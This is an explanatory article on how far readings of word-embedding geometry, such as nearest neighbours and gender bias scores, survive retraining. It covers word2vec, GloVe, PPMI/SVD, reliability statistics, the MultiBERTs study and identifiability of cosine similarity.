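# How reliable are interpretations of embedding spaces when the model is retrained?

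## How meaning is read from learned vectors, and what changes between runs

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to a word, text, image or graph node. The embeddings from one trained model make up its embedding space. Researchers read meaning from the geometry of this space, assuming that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. This assumption is older than neural methods. *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability* (Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn, 2018) traces it to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954.

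A run is one complete training of a model, from initial values to final vectors. Most methods for producing embeddings involve chance, so two runs on the same text usually give different vectors. Some of what a researcher reads from the vectors, such as which words lie closest to a given word, may also differ between runs. An interpretation is reliable to the extent that another run would reproduce it.

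### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a model with only two dimensions gave "frog" the vector (4, 3) and "toad" the vector (6, 8). The dot product is 4 × 6 + 3 × 8 = 48, the lengths are 5 and 10, and the cosine is 48/50 = 0.96. Here are some other invented words in the same space:

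| Word | Vector | Cosine with "frog" | Angle from "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| toad | (6, 8) | 0.96 | 16.3° |
| newt | (24, 7) | 0.94 | 20.6° |
| lizard | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 53.1° |
| piano | (3, −4) | 0.00 | 90.0° |

The k nearest neighbours of a word are the k words with the highest cosine to it, so the nearest neighbour of "frog" is "toad", followed by "newt". Their angles to "frog" differ by about four degrees. If another run turned "newt" five degrees towards "frog" and changed nothing else, the cosine of "newt" would rise to 0.963 and "newt" would become the nearest neighbour.

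Real spaces have from 50 to several hundred dimensions and vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words, but the procedure is the same. The Stanford NLP Group, which distributes the GloVe embeddings described below, lists the closest words to "frog" in one of its spaces as "frogs", "toad", "litoria", "leptodactylidae", "rana", "lizard" and "eleutherodactylus". Four of these are scientific names for groups of frogs. Other readings also use cosines. For example, one common kind of bias score is the difference between two cosines.

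### From text to vectors

The best-known algorithm family is word2vec, from Google. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes its skip-gram version, which trains vectors to predict the words around a given word. Each word has two vectors, one for when it is the focus word and one for when it is in another word's context. The word vectors start as random numbers. The algorithm then moves through the text and adjusts the vectors to raise the dot product for each pair of a focus word and a nearby context word.

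Raising dot products alone would make everything similar to everything, so the method also needs counterexamples. In negative sampling, the algorithm draws k "noise" words at random for each real pair and pushes their dot products with the focus word down. For a focus vector w, a real context vector c and noise vectors n₁ to nₖ, training tries to maximise

log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

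Mikolov and colleagues suggest 5 to 20 noise words for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. Two other steps are also random. First, because words like "the" carry little information about their neighbours, the algorithm randomly discards occurrences of frequent words, each with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. Second, the algorithm randomly skips context words, and skips distant ones more often. With a window of five words on each side, Hellrich and colleagues explain, this step always keeps a context word next to the focus word but keeps one five places away only one time in five.

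GloVe, which Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, introduced a year later, begins by counting. It makes one pass through the corpus and fills a table X, whose entry Xᵢⱼ records how often word j occurs near word i, with a pair d words apart adding 1/d to the count. The reasoning behind the method is that ratios between such counts carry meaning. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens (roughly, words), "solid" was 8.9 times as probable near "ice" as near "steam", whereas for "gas" the ratio was 0.085 and for "fashion", which has little to do with either, 0.96. GloVe therefore looks for vectors whose dot products match the logarithms of the counts, by minimising the sum over all word pairs of

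f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · cⱼ + aᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

where wᵢ is a word vector, cⱼ a context vector, and aᵢ and bⱼ are adjustable constants for the two words. The weight f grows with the count up to 100 and then stays at 1, which keeps rare and noisy pairs from counting too much. The vectors again start from random values, and the training procedure visits the non-zero entries of the table in random order.

A third approach factorises the table directly. It too starts with co-occurrence counts, but then replaces each count with a measure of association called positive pointwise mutual information, or PPMI:

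PPMI(i, j) = max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))])

The fraction compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. If each makes up 1% of the data, chance would pair them in 0.01% of cases. If they actually occur together in 0.08%, the ratio is 8 and the PPMI is log 8, or about 2.1. Pairs that occur together less often than chance predicts get a PPMI of 0. The last step is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the PPMI table M as a product UΣVᵀ and orders its components by size. Keeping only the d largest gives each word a vector of d numbers, taken from its row of U. SVD requires no choice of initial values. Latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older method, applies the same decomposition to a table of words by documents.

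All three approaches compress information about which words occur together. Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that skip-gram with negative sampling also implicitly factorises a table of pointwise mutual information, shifted by a constant. However, chance affects the results of the three approaches to different degrees.

Everything so far concerns static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Language models such as BERT and the GPT series produce contextual embeddings, computing a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it. A researcher who wants a single vector for "bank" has to choose a layer and average over many sentences. These models also start from random weights and process their training data in some particular order,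 so retraining raises the same problem. Studying it takes much more computing than it does for static models, which can feasibly be trained dozens of times. Static embeddings are also still used where computing power or data is limited, and in work that aims at interpretation.

### Two uses of embeddings

How much this matters depends on what the vectors are for. Antoniak and Mimno, in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, distinguish a downstream-centred use from a corpus-centred one. In downstream-centred work, the vectors are inputs to another system, such as one that finds the names of people and places in text. Developers pick the largest corpus they can get and care about its origin only if it affects how well the vectors help with the task. In corpus-centred work, researchers study the corpus itself, using relations between vectors as evidence about the language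 and culture of the people who wrote it. Antoniak and Mimno compare this to a simulated survey in which those people free-associate from a word the researcher supplies.

Developers and social scientists may treat the same property of an embedding space differently. If the vectors for occupations lean towards one gender, a developer may want to filter out that association before using the vectors, while a social scientist may want to measure it as evidence of bias in the texts.

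Individual distances matter far more to a corpus-centred researcher than to a downstream system. A downstream system trains on whatever vectors it receives and can adapt to their arrangement, and its developers judge it by its accuracy over thousands of examples, so one misplaced word rarely matters. Retraining can still cause problems for such systems. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, studied how many of a system's individual predictions change when its embeddings change, and engineers at three companies told them that instability from retraining was among their largest problems. But the corpus-centred researcher has no later stage of training to compensate for an error. Someone who asks whether two American appeals courts think differently about a subject may compare the ten words nearest to one term in each court's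 opinions, and those ten words are the evidence. A word that enters the list because of a 0.02 difference in cosine can change the researcher's conclusion.

Corpus-centred work also tends to rely on small collections that nobody can enlarge. Antoniak and Mimno give the example of English books from the 18th century.

### What can differ between runs

"Training the model again" can mean several things, and the algorithms respond to different ones.

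| What differs | word2vec (skip-gram) | GloVe | PPMI with SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial values | Yes | Yes | No initial values |
| Random sampling during training | Yes: noise words, discarded words, context words | Yes: order of table entries | Only if the software drops words at random or uses a randomised solver |
| Document order | Yes | No | No |
| Documents included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Updated corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
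| Settings such as dimension | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Document order affects word2vec because it updates its vectors as it processes the text, so early passages update vectors that are still mostly random. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, note that GloVe and PPMI avoid this because both build the complete table of word co-occurrence counts before computing vectors.

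Whether PPMI involves random sampling depends on the software. Wendlandt and colleagues treat PPMI as having no random component, while Antoniak and Mimno, who mean a different implementation, list it among methods whose results can vary on an unchanged corpus. Their implementation, which is widely used, can drop words at random before it fills the table, as word2vec does in training. It normally does so with a fixed random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, and Antoniak and Mimno removed that seed so that the variation would show. SVD in its ordinary form adds no randomness, as Hellrich and colleagues explain, and the sampling can be made deterministic by adding a fraction of a count for each pair where the software would otherwise keep or drop the whole pair. For LSA, Antoniak and Mimno used a randomised solver, so the randomness enters at the decomposition.

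To separate the sources of variation, Antoniak and Mimno trained models in three settings. In the fixed setting, every run receives the same documents in the same order, so only the algorithm's randomness varies. The shuffled setting changes the order. The bootstrap setting draws documents with replacement until there are as many as in the original corpus, so three documents A, B and C might become B, A, A. On average, a bootstrap sample of a large corpus omits a little over a third of the documents and repeats others. This matters most for words that are common in one document and rare everywhere else, such as a defendant's name, which may be missing from a sample that omits the one court opinion mentioning it.

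A bootstrap sample imitates a different collection that someone might have gathered from the same source. An updated corpus differs because the world and its language may have changed. Leszczynski and colleagues used two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each of roughly 4.5 billion tokens, to simulate a company retraining its system to keep it current. Differences between the resulting spaces combine the effects of changes in the text with the chance variation that two runs on the same copy would show.

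The researcher chooses the settings or accepts the software's defaults. Settings include the number of dimensions, the width of the context window, the number of passes through the data, and the minimum frequency for a word to enter the vocabulary. Leszczynski and colleagues add numerical precision, the number of bits used to store each coordinate. Strictly, changing a setting produces a different model rather than a repeat of the old one. Settings still belong among the changes between runs because a researcher who reports a neighbour list has usually picked one combination of settings out of many reasonable ones.

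### Downloaded vectors are one draw

Many researchers download a file of vectors rather than train their own. The file does not change, so everyone who computes neighbour lists from it in the same way gets the same lists.

That agreement doesn't show what another run would have produced, because the published file is the outcome of one set of random choices. Hellrich and Hahn (2016), in *Bad Company*, make the same point about fixing the starting values and the processing order, which replaces "a random distortion with a fixed one" and gives only "faux reliability", useful for testing software. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, apply the argument to pre-trained vectors. The variation between possible runs remains, but someone with a single file can't see it. A truly deterministic method is different because it makes no random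 choices, though its results still depend on which documents happened to be in the corpus.

In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained new GloVe vectors to replace those of 2014, which had no entry for "covid", and they state the random seeds they used, 123 and 2024. Any other seeds would have given an equally legitimate set of vectors. Stating the seeds helps others reproduce the same vectors, but it does not show how much the vectors would differ with other seeds. Comparing the old files with the new ones does not isolate the effect of chance either, because the new Wikipedia text is about twice the size of the old, the accompanying collection of news articles is included twice to restore the balance, and the vocabulary is larger.

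Researchers cannot reproduce the 2014 vectors exactly because, as Carlson and colleagues acknowledge, the original release did not carefully document its data versions and preprocessing. To find out how much an interpretation of those vectors depends on chance, a researcher has to train new models on another corpus and then argue that the result also applies to the 2014 vectors.

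## When variation between runs counts as error

Suppose a researcher trains static embeddings and finds that "journalist" lies slightly closer to words like "he" and "man" than to words like "she" and "woman". The researcher writes, "This profession is associated with men." A second training run on the same text puts "journalist" slightly closer to the female words. Whether the first result was an error depends on what the researcher's claim was about.

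### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence could describe the trained model, the procedure that produced it, the corpus, or the people who wrote the corpus.

| What the claim is about | The claim in full | Does a change with a new random seed count as error? | Does a change with a new sample of documents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model | In this file of vectors, "journalist" lies closer to the male words. | No | No |
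| The training procedure | This algorithm, with these settings and this corpus, tends to place "journalist" closer to the male words. | Yes, if the researcher judged from one run | No, a new corpus makes a new procedure |
| The corpus | These texts use "journalist" in contexts more like those of the male words. | Yes | No, the texts are different |
| The people who wrote it | The writers associate journalists with men. | Yes | Yes |

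Retraining cannot refute the claim about one model. If a company uses a file of vectors to rank job applicants, it needs to know how that file represents "journalist", and files it doesn't use are irrelevant.

A claim about a training procedure covers every run the procedure could produce. One run is a sample of size one, and its difference from the average over runs is sampling error. The spread between runs is also a property of the procedure, and a developer may want to know it before training a model for release. Researchers often make claims about a training procedure based on a single model. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, object to measuring bias in one published language model and reporting it as a property of the architecture and training corpus, because the scores they measured changed with the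 random seed.

For a claim about the corpus, all variation between seeds is error, because the texts stay the same while the measurement changes. A researcher can avoid this error by using a score that requires no training and therefore no random seed. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) compares embedding scores with a score of this kind, based on co-occurrence counts. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely a word is to appear near female words than near male ones. However, this score captures only which words occur near each other, whereas embeddings can also capture that two words occur in similar contexts.

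Anyone who uses a model as evidence about a corpus also assumes that the model reflects the corpus. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested this assumption on two language models. The models' preferences for stereotypical sentences correlated with how strongly the relevant words were associated in the training text. The correlation was absent before training and appeared early in training. This supports the assumption for large collections of sentences, but it may not hold for a single profession.

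The claim about people needs the most support because the seed, the choice of documents, and the step from texts to beliefs can all mislead. Valentini and colleagues cite a finding by Garg and colleagues that the gender bias of professions in historical texts follows the percentage of women who worked in them. But employment doesn't always match belief. In *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022), van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues note that women may hold most of the jobs in an occupation that people still think of as male. They also warn that showing that a score measures a model's bias well does not mean it measures a society's bias well.

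Retraining may also involve a change of settings, such as the number of dimensions. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, propose a rule for deciding whether such a change is noise. If the reported result names the setting, as in "100-dimensional vectors", the researcher should report a separate result for each value. If the result does not name the setting, and any value could stand in for any other, the researcher should average over the values. Li and Ni recommend making this choice before the analysis and keeping results separate when in doubt, because averaging can hide a reversal. In one of their comparisons, on a set of science questions, the language model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two. The average is a 6.4-point lead for Qwen.

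### Target values, run noise and reliability

Li and Ni write each measurement as a target value plus noise:

yᵢₛ = tᵢ + eᵢₛ

Here yᵢₛ is the score of item i (say, a profession) in run s, the target value tᵢ is the item's average score over all the runs that the procedure could produce, and eᵢₛ is the noise in run s. Claims about the procedure therefore depend on tᵢ. For a claim about one model, the observed score is enough. Claims about the corpus or its writers also require assuming that tᵢ reflects them.

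Reliability is the share of the variance between items that comes from their target values:

reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the target values across items and σ² is the variance of the noise. A reliability of 1 means that retraining would reproduce all the differences between items, and 0 means that it would reproduce none of them.

Nobody can observe target values directly, but a researcher with at least two runs can estimate reliability from the intraclass correlation. This compares how much the items differ from each other with how much the runs disagree about the same item. Here are invented bias scores for four professions, where a positive score means closer to the male words:

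| Profession | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| carpenter | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| engineer | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| journalist | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| nurse | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

Each score lies 0.02 from its profession's mean. The eight squared distances add up to 0.0032, and dividing by 4 (the number of professions times the number of runs minus one) gives the mean square within professions, MSW = 0.0008. The variance of the four means is 0.006, and multiplying it by the number of runs gives the mean square between professions, MSB = 0.012. With K runs, the intraclass correlation for a single run is

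(MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (K − 1) MSW) = 0.0112 / 0.0128 = 0.875

The formula subtracts MSW because noise alone would make the means differ a little even if all the professions had the same target value.

An estimated 87.5% of the variance between these professions comes from their target values. Yet "journalist" is associated with men in the first run and with women in the second. Even when reliability is high for a set of items, a conclusion about an item near the dividing line can change between runs.

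Reliability also depends on which items the researcher measures. If four other professions have means of 0.07, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and the two runs again differ by 0.04 on each, the noise is the same but the intraclass correlation falls to 0.25, because these professions differ less from each other. A reliability from a list that mixes carpenters with nurses is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of comparisons among similar occupations. Estimates from few runs can also be inaccurate. Li and Ni used two runs to estimate the reliability of scores for how hard individual images are to learn, and some of their estimates were below zero, although a true reliability cannot be negative.

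Sometimes a run shifts all the scores together. If the second run in the example had added another 0.05 to every score, the correlation between the runs would not change, but all four professions would lean towards men. The intraclass correlation used here counts the shift as noise and would fall to 0.71. Li and Ni describe another version that separates shared shifts from the rest of the noise. That version suits a researcher who only wants to rank professions, but one who wants to say which professions are associated with men has to count the shift as error.

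### The MultiBERTs: one model or its procedure

Thousands of papers have studied BERT, but most published results rely on a few released copies because retraining the model is expensive. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes such a copy, which it calls an artifact, from the procedure, which comprises the architecture, the training data, the method of setting initial values and the loss function (the quantity that training minimises). Experiments on a released copy support conclusions about that artifact, but those conclusions may not hold for the procedure.

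To study the procedure, researchers trained 25 new copies of BERT that differ from each other only in their initial weights and the order of the training data. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The original BERT fell within the range of the new copies on most tests, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on a reading comprehension test. Small differences in the training set-up may partly explain these two results.

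Sellam and colleagues then measured gender bias in coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to. Their test sentences, from the Winogender dataset, cover 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. For each occupation, the researchers recorded how the system's choices differed between male and female pronouns. The bias score is the correlation between these 60 values and US statistics on the gender make-up of the occupations, so a score near 1 means the system's choices closely follow the statistics.

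Each system consisted of one copy of BERT, kept fixed, and a small network trained on top of it. The researchers trained five such networks per copy and averaged their bias scores. Across the 25 copies, these averages were 0.45 ± 0.11, where the second number is the spread between copies. Because five networks are a small sample, the averages would vary somewhat even if the copies were interchangeable. To estimate how much, the researchers repeatedly drew five networks at random from the whole collection, regardless of copy. The averages of these random sets were 0.45 ± 0.05. The variance of the actual averages is nearly five times as large, so most of it comes from differences between the copies of BERT. Overall accuracy barely varied, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, and would not have revealed these differences.

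The team checked the result by training 25 networks on each of five copies. The bias scores of four copies became closer, but the fifth still differed, with a score of 0.571 versus 0.368 for the comparison copy (p = 0.009).

These results measure the behaviour of a downstream system rather than the geometry of BERT's vectors, because the bias score contains no distance or cosine between those vectors. The network on top learns its own way of using the vectors, and it might amplify a small geometric difference or be unaffected by a large one.

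### An unreliable measure or a different model

A bias score can change with the seed for two reasons, which van der Wal and colleagues think researchers should distinguish. The measure may be unreliable and give different scores to equally biased models, or the models may have learned different amounts of bias. The distinction does not matter for a claim about the corpus, because the texts are the same in either case. It matters a great deal for a claim about one model, because a real difference is a correct finding about that model, while an unreliable measure makes the finding worthless.

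One way to separate measurement error from real differences between models is to measure the same model several times. Recomputing a cosine from the same file always gives the same number, so with static embeddings the researcher has to vary something that should not matter, such as which male and female words go into the score. If one model's scores vary as much as the scores of different models, the measure is the more likely cause. The MultiBERTs experiment applied this test by training many networks on the same copy of BERT, and the results showed that the differences between copies were real.

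Tang and Jiang found a difference between seeds that came largely from the measure. They had BERT fill in the first word of sentences such as "___ is a nurse" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". They calculated scores with and without a correction for BERT's general preference for "he", which they estimated from a single sentence with no profession in it. With the correction, how much the scores fluctuated late in training seemed to depend on the seed, but most of that dependence disappeared without it. The correction did not explain all the variation between seeds, because scores for individual professions agreed only moderately even when it was left out.

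Van der Wal and colleagues suggest comparing a model's scores after, say, 99% and 100% of its training, which requires only one run. The model should hardly have changed in between, so a large change in its score suggests error in the measure.

A second measure of the same bias can also help distinguish real differences between models from error. If the models really differ, the same ones should score as more biased on both measures. Yahia and colleagues applied two tests of stereotyping to ten versions of a language model, each trained with a different seed. The versions closest to neutral on one test were not the closest on the other. This is evidence against a single underlying level of bias that differs between versions, although the two tests may cover different stereotypes.

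Researchers can also change the models on purpose. Sellam and colleagues trained each copy of BERT further on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and it fell for most copies. If the score were mostly noise, it would not fall so consistently.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite judgement about their own scores in *PolyPythias*. They trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, and scores on gender bias tests varied widely. They suspect this variation comes from unreliable tests, which may have too few items or badly written ones, rather than from real differences in bias. They did not test this explanation, whereas Sellam and colleagues did test theirs. The two projects also used different models and measures, so both may be right.

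### Why a reliable score can still be invalid

Validity is the extent to which a score measures what the researcher says it measures. Low reliability limits validity because noise weakens a score's correlation with anything else. If a score has a reliability of 0.25 and its noise is independent of the other measure, its expected correlation with even a perfect measure of the same thing is at most √0.25, or 0.5. However, high reliability does not establish validity.

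In *The Proxy Presumption*, for example, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used sentence embeddings to score online comments for gratitude. They computed the score in eight ways, varying the embedding model, the method of combining word vectors and the treatment of capitals and punctuation. The intraclass correlation was 0.85 for a single version and 0.98 for the average of all eight. Yet the topic and style of the comments predicted about 78% of the variance in a gratitude score of this kind, and almost all of that came from topic. They did not retrain any embedding model, so the correlations describe reliability across reasonable choices of method rather than across seeds.

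Some of the overlap behind that figure is legitimate, because the topic variables came from the words in each comment and people express gratitude with particular words. Adding the score to topic and style also improved predictions of which comments human readers had labelled as grateful. But a comment that began "Yeah thank you" and went on to insult someone also received a high score. An error like this can recur in every version of a score without lowering its reliability.

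Reliability is easier to demonstrate than validity. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers that propose computational measures of social concepts. Eleven fully reported some form of reliability, most often agreement between human annotators. None of the 17 fully showed that its measure was distinct from things like topic and style.

Valentini and colleagues found a systematic error in gender bias scores for word embeddings by randomly shuffling all the words of English Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but removed any connection between professions and gender. They made five shuffled versions, trained skip-gram and GloVe embeddings on them and averaged each word's bias scores. Frequent words still showed male bias, which was strong for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words showed female bias. The researchers argue that this happens because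 embeddings encode word frequency as well as meaning, and male words are more common. In their corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times.

In the measurement model, this kind of error is part of the target value. It differs between frequent and rare words and recurs from run to run, so it adds to τ² and can make the score look more reliable. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise but not the frequency effect.

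## Which geometric facts the training objective fixes

Runs differ partly because of random sampling and because training stops short of the best solution. But they could differ even if each solved its training problem perfectly, because the problem may have many equally good solutions with different geometry. A property of an embedding space is identifiable if the training objective or the model's output probabilities determine it, at least up to a stated class of transformations. For word2vec and GloVe, simple algebra shows that the cosine between two words is not identifiable from the objective alone.

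### Stretching an axis at no cost

In the training objectives for skip-gram and GloVe, a word vector appears only in dot products with context vectors. Researchers compare word vectors with each other when they list neighbours or compute bias scores, but neither objective contains such a comparison.

Suppose someone multiplies every word vector by a matrix C and every context vector by the transpose of C's inverse. All the products stay the same:

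(Cw) · ((C⁻¹)ᵀc) = w · c

C can be any linear transformation that has an inverse, including stretches and shears that change angles. Orthogonal transformations, the rotations and reflections that preserve all lengths and angles, are a small subset of these.

This invented example has three words, q, a and b, and one context vector, c. The map multiplies the second coordinate of each word vector by 3 and divides the second coordinate of c by 3.

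| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| q | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| a | (2, 1) | (2, 3) |
| b | (1, 3) | (1, 9) |
| c | (2, 3) | (2, 1) |
| q · c | 5 | 5 |
| a · c | 7 | 7 |
| b · c | 11 | 11 |
| Cosine of q and a | 0.949 | 0.965 |
| Cosine of q and b | 0.894 | 0.978 |

The stretch leaves the value of the training objective unchanged, but it changes the nearest neighbour of q from a to b. Any stretch of more than √3 (about 1.73) reverses the order. A bias score can change sign in the same way. If a were a female word and b a male one, q would be closer to the female word by about 0.05 before the stretch and closer to the male word by about 0.01 after it.

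Rotating all the vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves their cosines unchanged. For example, a quarter turn gives q = (−1, 1), a = (−1, 2) and b = (−3, 1), and the cosine of q is still 0.949 with a and 0.894 with b. Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and their combinations are the only linear maps that preserve every cosine. Rotating one space to align it with another therefore cannot restore cosines that a stretch has changed.

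### How many dimensions remain free

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, worked out the size of this mismatch between what training fixes and what cosines depend on. For embeddings with d dimensions, C has d² entries that someone can vary freely as long as C stays invertible. Any such C factors into an orthogonal matrix and an upper triangular one, which stretches and shears. The orthogonal part accounts for d(d − 1)/2 dimensions of freedom and uniform scaling for one more, and neither affects cosines. That leaves

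d² − d(d − 1)/2 − 1 = d(d + 1)/2 − 1

dimensions in which the cosines can change while the objective does not. In the two-dimensional example there are 2. With 300 dimensions, a common choice for word vectors, there are 45,149.

Researchers who use SVD have long explored a small part of this freedom, often without describing it that way. The recipe given earlier takes a word's vector from the matrix U, but many people multiply U's columns by the singular values raised to a power they tune. Carrington and colleagues point out that every power solves the same factorisation problem equally well. They also tried arbitrary multipliers on LSA vectors, including random numbers and the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, and found that the singular values did no better than these when the resulting cosines were compared with human ratings of word similarity.

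They then searched for the multipliers that made downloaded 300-dimensional vectors agree best with human ratings. On a test of 353 word pairs, the rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec. These gains are probably inflated, because they adjusted 300 multipliers and used the same word pairs for tuning and testing. Still, two embedding methods can differ by less than this on such a test, so a small lead for one method may reflect which of its equally good solutions someone used.

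One remedy is to restrict the solutions in advance. Carrington and colleagues show that if V, the matrix with one column per word, must satisfy VVᵀ = I, the remaining solutions differ only by an orthogonal transformation and so have the same cosines. This condition makes the rows of V, one per dimension, orthogonal and equal in length. Vectors taken directly from U in the SVD recipe already satisfy it. To make the coordinates unique as well, Carrington and colleagues require the dimensions of the context vectors to be orthogonal, to be in descending order of size, and to each have a positive first non-zero entry.

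Whitening, a linear map, imposes the same condition on vectors that are already trained, apart from an overall scale. If q, a and b were the whole vocabulary, whitening either the original or the stretched vectors would give cosines with q of 0.877 for a and 0.415 for b. The two versions agree only because of a convention. Other words in the vocabulary would change the whitened cosines, which may not match people's judgements any better than the unwhitened ones. In tests by Carrington and colleagues, the constraint raised GloVe's correlation on the 353 pairs from 0.601 to 0.641 but lowered word2vec's from 0.700 to 0.645.

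### The dispute over cosine similarity

The same freedom exists in recommender systems, which learn vectors for users and for items such as films. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found that it depends on the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large numbers in the solution. They studied a linear model that approximates a table X of users and items by XABᵀ, where the rows of B are the item vectors and the rows of XA the user vectors. They compared two common objectives:

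1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

The double bars with a square stand for the sum of the squared entries of a table, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The first objective's penalty depends only on the product ABᵀ, so stretching a dimension of A and shrinking the same dimension of B by the same factor leaves the objective unchanged. The second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately, which fixes the scale of each dimension. Suppose one user number and one item number must have a product of 6. The pairs (1, 6) and (2, 3) both have a product penalty of 36, but their separate penalties, which are sums of squares, are 37 and 13. The minimum is 12, where both numbers equal √6. Solutions to the second objective therefore differ only by rotations and reflections, which don't change the cosines.

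The first objective permits rescalings that leave the predictions unchanged but can make the cosines absurd. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero, so every item is similar only to itself. Another gives quite different cosines. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five clusters, and trained 50-dimensional vectors. Three moderate rescalings of one solution produced visibly different patterns of item similarity. Developers have good reasons to use the first kind of penalty, because it often predicts new data better and, in linear models, is equivalent to randomly dropping inputs during training.

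Bouhsine (2026, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*) accepts the algebra but blames the training objective rather than the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, a stretch will usually break that rule, so the stretched vectors are no longer a solution. Normalising after training doesn't help, because a cosine doesn't depend on length. In the example above, dividing the stretched vectors by their lengths leaves their cosines at 0.965 and 0.978.

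Bouhsine's proof that the axes cannot be rescaled has a gap. He requires every vector to keep length 1 and concludes that every vector must be zero along any stretched or shrunk axis, but a stretch along one axis can cancel a shrinkage along another. For example, if all the vectors have the form (±0.707, ±0.707), multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 turns them into (±0.866, ±0.5). They still have length 1, but the cosine between (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) rises from 0 to 0.5.

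The result does hold when the vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. The vocabulary needs at least d(d + 1)/2 words, or 45,150 for 300 dimensions, to rule out every invertible map other than rotations and reflections, not just the rescaling of axes. Many vocabularies are larger than that, so the gap may matter little in practice.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Steck and colleagues list training with cosine similarity as a remedy, and Bouhsine agrees that cosines are unreliable for vectors trained on plain dot products. Skip-gram and GloVe train their vectors this way. Some sentence-embedding models and CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, normalise their vectors during training. The objection about rescaling largely doesn't apply to those models, but a unique cosine may still be a poor measure of similarity in meaning.

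### Training may favour some solutions

The algebra shows which solutions are equally good. It doesn't show that training reaches all of them, or even that two runs ever differ by a large stretching of the space. Runs of the same software draw their starting values from the same distribution and use the same penalties and update rule, which may lead them to similar solutions.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) contains an argument of this kind. It considers a table W of word vectors and a table W′ of context vectors, one row per word, trained so that WW′ᵀ approximates a target table M. As in the other models, many pairs of tables fit equally well. But if training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the difference

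WᵀW − W′ᵀW′

never changes. The diagonal of WᵀW records the total size of each dimension across all the word vectors, and the rest records how the dimensions overlap. If the word and context tables start out balanced in this sense, they stay balanced.

Stretching a dimension would destroy the balance. If the second dimension had the same total squared size in both tables, stretching it by 3 on the word side and shrinking it by 3 on the context side would make the word total 81 times the context total. When the tables use all their dimensions, only rotations and reflections turn one balanced solution into another with the same products. In the analysis, the starting values are exactly balanced, and with enough dimensions the dot products between word vectors depend only on M. Every run would then end with the same cosines, although the objective alone allows many others.

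Real training only approximates these conditions. Ordinary random starting values are not exactly balanced, although the imbalance matters less when those values are small compared with the final vectors. Training software also takes finite steps on samples of the data, and some update rules adjust the step size separately for each coordinate, which breaks the conservation law. Starting values and update rules can therefore limit the variation but not remove it.

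Carrington and colleagues think different runs probably reach different parts of the solution set. They note that GloVe's word and context vectors play the same role when the table of counts is symmetric, but still end up different. Pennington and colleagues attribute this difference to the vectors' random starting values. This evidence is indirect because it compares two tables from one run rather than the cosines from two runs. Balanced solutions can also have different word and context tables.

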